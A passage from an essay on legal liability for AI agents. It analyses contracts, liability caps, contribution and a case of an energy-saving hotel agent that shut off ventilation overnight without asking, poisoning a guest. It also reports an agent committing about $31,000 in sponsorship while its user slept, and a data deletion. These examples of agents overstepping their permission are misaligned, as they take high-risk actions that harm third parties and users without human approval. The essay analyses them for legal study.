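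A warning has to give the client a decision to make, which "Agents may behave unexpectedly" doesn't do. IMDA's working group worried that every firm in the supply chain could use such disclaimers to pass on its risk, leaving the end user with all of it. It wanted suppliers to describe an agent's abilities and limits in language users could understand. For the hotel, an adequate warning would name the danger to sleeping guests and the minimum airflow that would prevent it. Before release, the developer should send the warning to someone with authority over the buildings.

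The chain would still have to prove that it would have acted differently if warned. If the chain's emails showed that it rejected every safety measure that cost money, the developer could argue that its own failure to warn made no difference.

### What contracts for agents usually say

Many suppliers of agents still use terms written for ordinary software. According to Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026), they typically provide the product "as is" and tell customers not to rely on its outputs, which for an agent include its actions. Any indemnity (a promise to cover the customer's losses) usually covers only intellectual property claims, not claims by people the agent injures. Suppliers also exclude lost profits and indirect losses, and cap the rest of their liability at the fees paid. Under these terms, the hotel chain could have to pay most of the guest's compensation even if it had set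 up the agent correctly.

Lander & Rogers' *Agentic AI contracts*, which the Australian law firm wrote after the PocketOS deletion, recommends terms aimed at behaviour that nobody asked for:

- a list of prohibited actions, such as deleting data or altering audit logs;
- "negative testing", in which the agent must refuse dangerous commands before the client accepts delivery;
- a precisely worded purpose, so that the agent can't treat a broad aim as permission for anything that serves it;
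- human approval before the agent gains new tools or permissions;
- continuing duties on the supplier to monitor the agent and keep records of what it does.

A list of prohibited actions, like the chain's constraints, covers only what somebody thought of, and none of the firm's examples would have kept the fans running. The purpose clause could cover harms nobody had listed. If the contract had defined the agent's purpose as saving energy "while keeping the air in every room safe to breathe", the all-night shut-off would have been a breach even though nobody had mentioned fans.

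Negative testing would have helped only if somebody had thought to test ventilation. Monitoring depends less on predicting the exact danger. A duty to send the chain a weekly list of equipment the agent had turned off might have exposed the problem before anyone fell ill.

#### Caps and excluded losses

Lander & Rogers doubts that suppliers will accept unlimited responsibility for how an agent behaves, but expects them to accept liability for failing to carry out duties they can control, such as regular testing. The client might then find it easier to prove that the developer missed a monthly test than to prove a general lack of care.

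Clients have more bargaining power with small application developers than with large model makers. This puts the developer in what A&O Shearman calls the "squeezed middle". Suppose the chain insists that the developer accept liability of up to $5 million, but the model maker caps its liability at the $20,000 the developer paid in fees. Even if the model were entirely to blame, the developer could recover only $20,000 under its contract with the model maker, and it or its insurer would have to pay the rest.

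English courts can refuse to enforce an unreasonable cap on liability. In *St Albans v ICL*, the supplier had limited its liability to £100,000, although the council's loss was over £1 million and the supplier had insurance for £50 million. The courts held that the cap was unreasonable. American courts are generally more willing to enforce caps between businesses, but many make an exception for gross negligence.

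Excluding "indirect" loss may also protect the supplier less than it expects. In *Hotel Services v Hilton* (2000), Hilton had to remove rented minibars from its rooms because they could leak ammonia. The contract excluded indirect and consequential loss, but the Court of Appeal held that Hilton could still recover the cost of removing the minibars and its lost profit on them, because both losses were direct. Many contracts therefore now exclude lost profits by name, and such a clause could stop the hotel chain from recovering its profit on the bookings it lost after the poisoning.

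### Why these terms do not defeat the guest's claim

Under the doctrine of privity, a contractual cap on the developer's liability to the hotel chain does not bind the guest, who is not a party to the contract. English law also prevents a business from using a contract term or notice to exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence, so the hotel could not avoid that liability with a disclaimer in its booking conditions.

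The developer and the client can still agree which of them will ultimately bear the cost. In *Thompson v T Lohan (Plant Hire)* (1987), a company hired out an excavator with a driver, whose negligence killed a man at a quarry. The man's widow won damages from the hire company, which then claimed the money from its customer under a contract that made the customer responsible for the driver's negligence. The Court of Appeal allowed this because the widow had her money whichever company paid.

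The chain could agree to indemnify the developer against every claim by a guest. The guest could still sue the developer and collect in full, and the developer would then claim the money from the chain. If the chain had gone bankrupt, the developer would bear the loss itself, so it should ask whether the chain has enough insurance to cover the indemnity.

### How a court divides the loss

Both firms may have caused the whole injury. The guest would have been safe if either the fans had stayed on or the boiler had been sound, so each firm's conduct satisfies the ordinary test of causation.

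*What's new in the UKJT's final legal statement on civil liability* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) describes a harder case from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's final statement. Two waste plants, one run by people and the other by an AI system, carelessly discharge equal amounts of waste into a river. Together the discharges push pollution past a harmful level, though neither would do so alone. In such a case, a court may hold a firm liable for materially contributing to the damage, a rule the hotel guest would not need.

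When two firms are liable for the same injury in England, the injured person can recover the full amount from either, under what is called joint and several liability. The firm that pays can then claim a contribution from the other under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. The court sets a just share, taking into account how far each firm was responsible. IMDA's working group thought that the control each firm had over the agent could guide the division. Because disputes over technical evidence can take a long time, it also discussed naming one firm to pay the injured person first and then recover from the others.

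American states differ on who bears the risk that one firm can't pay. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the guest's $5 million consists of $2 million for medical costs and lost wages and $3 million for pain and suffering, and that a jury puts 60% of the fault on the developer and 40% on a bankrupt hotel chain. The developer would pay:

| Rule | Calculation | Developer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm is liable for the whole loss | All of $5 million | $5 million |
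| Each firm is liable only for its own share | 60% of $5 million | $3 million |
| California's rule for negligence | All of $2 million, plus 60% of $3 million | $3.8 million |

If the developer pays less than the whole, the guest goes without the rest.

#### When the injured party or the client is also at fault

Courts can reduce an injured person's damages if that person was careless. Mishcon de Reya reports the taskforce's example of someone who follows an AI system's driving route despite knowing that it is hazardous and that a safer one exists. The sleeping guest did nothing comparable. A&O Shearman says this defence is more likely to matter in commercial settings, such as when a user ignores a supplier's warnings or fails to step in once errors appear.

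The hotel developer could use it if the chain sued for its own losses after ignoring complaints about stuffy air. In England, however, a court can reduce the chain's damages if the claim is that the developer was careless, but not if the claim is that the developer broke a strict promise, as the Court of Appeal held in *Barclays Bank v Fairclough* (1995), a case about contractors cleaning an asbestos roof. A fitness for purpose clause could therefore entitle the chain to full damages even if it had been careless too.

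### Duties that nobody can hand over

Some organisations owe a non-delegable duty, meaning they remain liable even if they hire somebody else to do the work. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's example is a hospital trust in England's National Health Service that buys a diagnostic tool from an AI developer. If a fault in the tool harms a patient, the trust can't avoid liability by blaming the developer, even if the trust took every reasonable step to keep the patient safe. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) says the trust could then recover from the developer through an indemnity in their contract or through the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978.

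Under the Act, the trust can recover a contribution only from someone who is also liable to the patient, and with pure software it would usually have to show that the developer had been negligent. *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), which sets out when these duties arise, also made the council answerable for a contractor's negligence, not for every accident. It is therefore uncertain what would happen if both the trust and the developer had been careful. A hospital that wants protection in that case needs an indemnity that doesn't depend on fault.

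Bishop and Richards-Gaskin note that non-delegable duties of this kind are rare, and give prisons, care homes and schools as examples. Hotel guests are less dependent than patients or prisoners, so an English hotel probably doesn't owe them one. The hotel might be able to defend itself by showing that it chose a competent developer and checked the work sensibly. Many American courts are stricter with businesses that invite the public onto their premises, and do not let them escape liability by blaming a contractor who made the premises unsafe.

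### "Acting with AI"

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes dividing liability according to how a person and an agent worked together. It distinguishes three types of interaction:

- Pure tool use: the person controls each step, and ordinary product liability applies.
- Collaborative planning: either the person sets a goal and the agent chooses how to reach it, or the agent gives advice and the person acts on it.
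- Autonomous drift: the agent pursues an aim that nobody gave it. The user is not liable, and the developer is strictly liable for a defective design.

To classify a harmful step, a court would use the agent's log to determine whether a person set an overall goal and whether the recorded steps connect that goal to the harm in an ordinary way. It would also check whether the agent stayed within its permissions and whether it took a high-risk step, such as one affecting third parties, without asking for confirmation.

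For the hotel, the answer to all four questions is yes. The agent had the power to stop the fans, and it did so without asking anyone, to save energy as the chain wanted. This makes the case one of collaborative planning in which the agent chose the method. Yao compares this to hiring an independent contractor, because a person who asks only for a result is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. Liability should then fall on the developer or deployer that gave the agent so much freedom.

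Yao applies the same reasoning to Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Such a general request should not count as permission for a large payment. But a user who knowingly lets an agent make such commitments alone may bear more of the fault. The same would apply to a hotel manager who read a specific warning about the fans and then turned off the approval step.

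Yao acknowledges that the firm most likely to be liable often controls the log, and suggests that courts should count missing records against that firm. IMDA's working group also pointed out that an agent's written reasoning may not accurately explain what it did. This matters less in the hotel case, because a plain record of commands would show when the fans stopped.

The proposal has a more serious weakness when a client has commissioned the agent. The log starts when the agent starts, so it misses what the developer and the hotel chain told each other beforehand, and the fairest division of the loss depends largely on that. Yao's rule also places liability on "the developer or deployer", and the hotel chain is the deployer. The comparison with a contractor doesn't settle which of them should pay. People who hire contractors escape liability partly because the victim can sue the contractor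 instead, but the guest can't sue the agent.

### Two records of the same project

The emails and meeting notes would therefore matter at least as much as the log. They might show that the developer gave a clear warning about ventilation and the chain overruled it to save money, or that neither firm mentioned ventilation. If both firms are liable to the guest, a court might divide the $5 million in each scenario as follows. These percentages are illustrative and don't come from any decided case.

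| | The developer warned and the chain overruled it | The developer said nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's share | 25% ($1.25 million) | 65% ($3.25 million) |
| Chain's share | 75% ($3.75 million) | 35% ($1.75 million) |

The developer that gave a warning still pays part of the loss, because it released the agent knowing of the danger. A judge who thought this especially serious might raise the developer's share to 40% or more. In a dispute between the two firms, though, the chain would struggle to claim that the developer had lacked skill and care, because the chain made an informed choice.

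Warning the client doesn't release the developer from a promise, however. If the developer had promised that the agent would be safe for occupied hotels, the chain could argue, after *Højgaard*, that the promise still stood even though the chain had approved the design. A developer whose client overrules it on safety should get the promise changed in writing or turn down the job.

If the developer said nothing, it bears the larger share of the loss because it chose what the agent could control and never asked what the fans were for. The chain still bears some of the loss because its boiler leaked and it gave the developer too little information about its buildings. If the chain had ignored an inspector's instruction to replace the boiler, its share might rise to 60%.

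A cap on liability could change either division. Suppose that the developer said nothing and that the contract limits everything the developer owes the chain, including contributions, to $200,000. If the guest sues only the chain, the chain pays $5 million and recovers $200,000, so it bears $4.8 million. If the guest sues only the developer, the developer pays $5 million and recovers the chain's $1.75 million share, so the developer bears $3.25 million. The chain's loss therefore differs by more than $3 million depending on which firm the guest sues, unless the contract also contains an indemnity for guests' claims.
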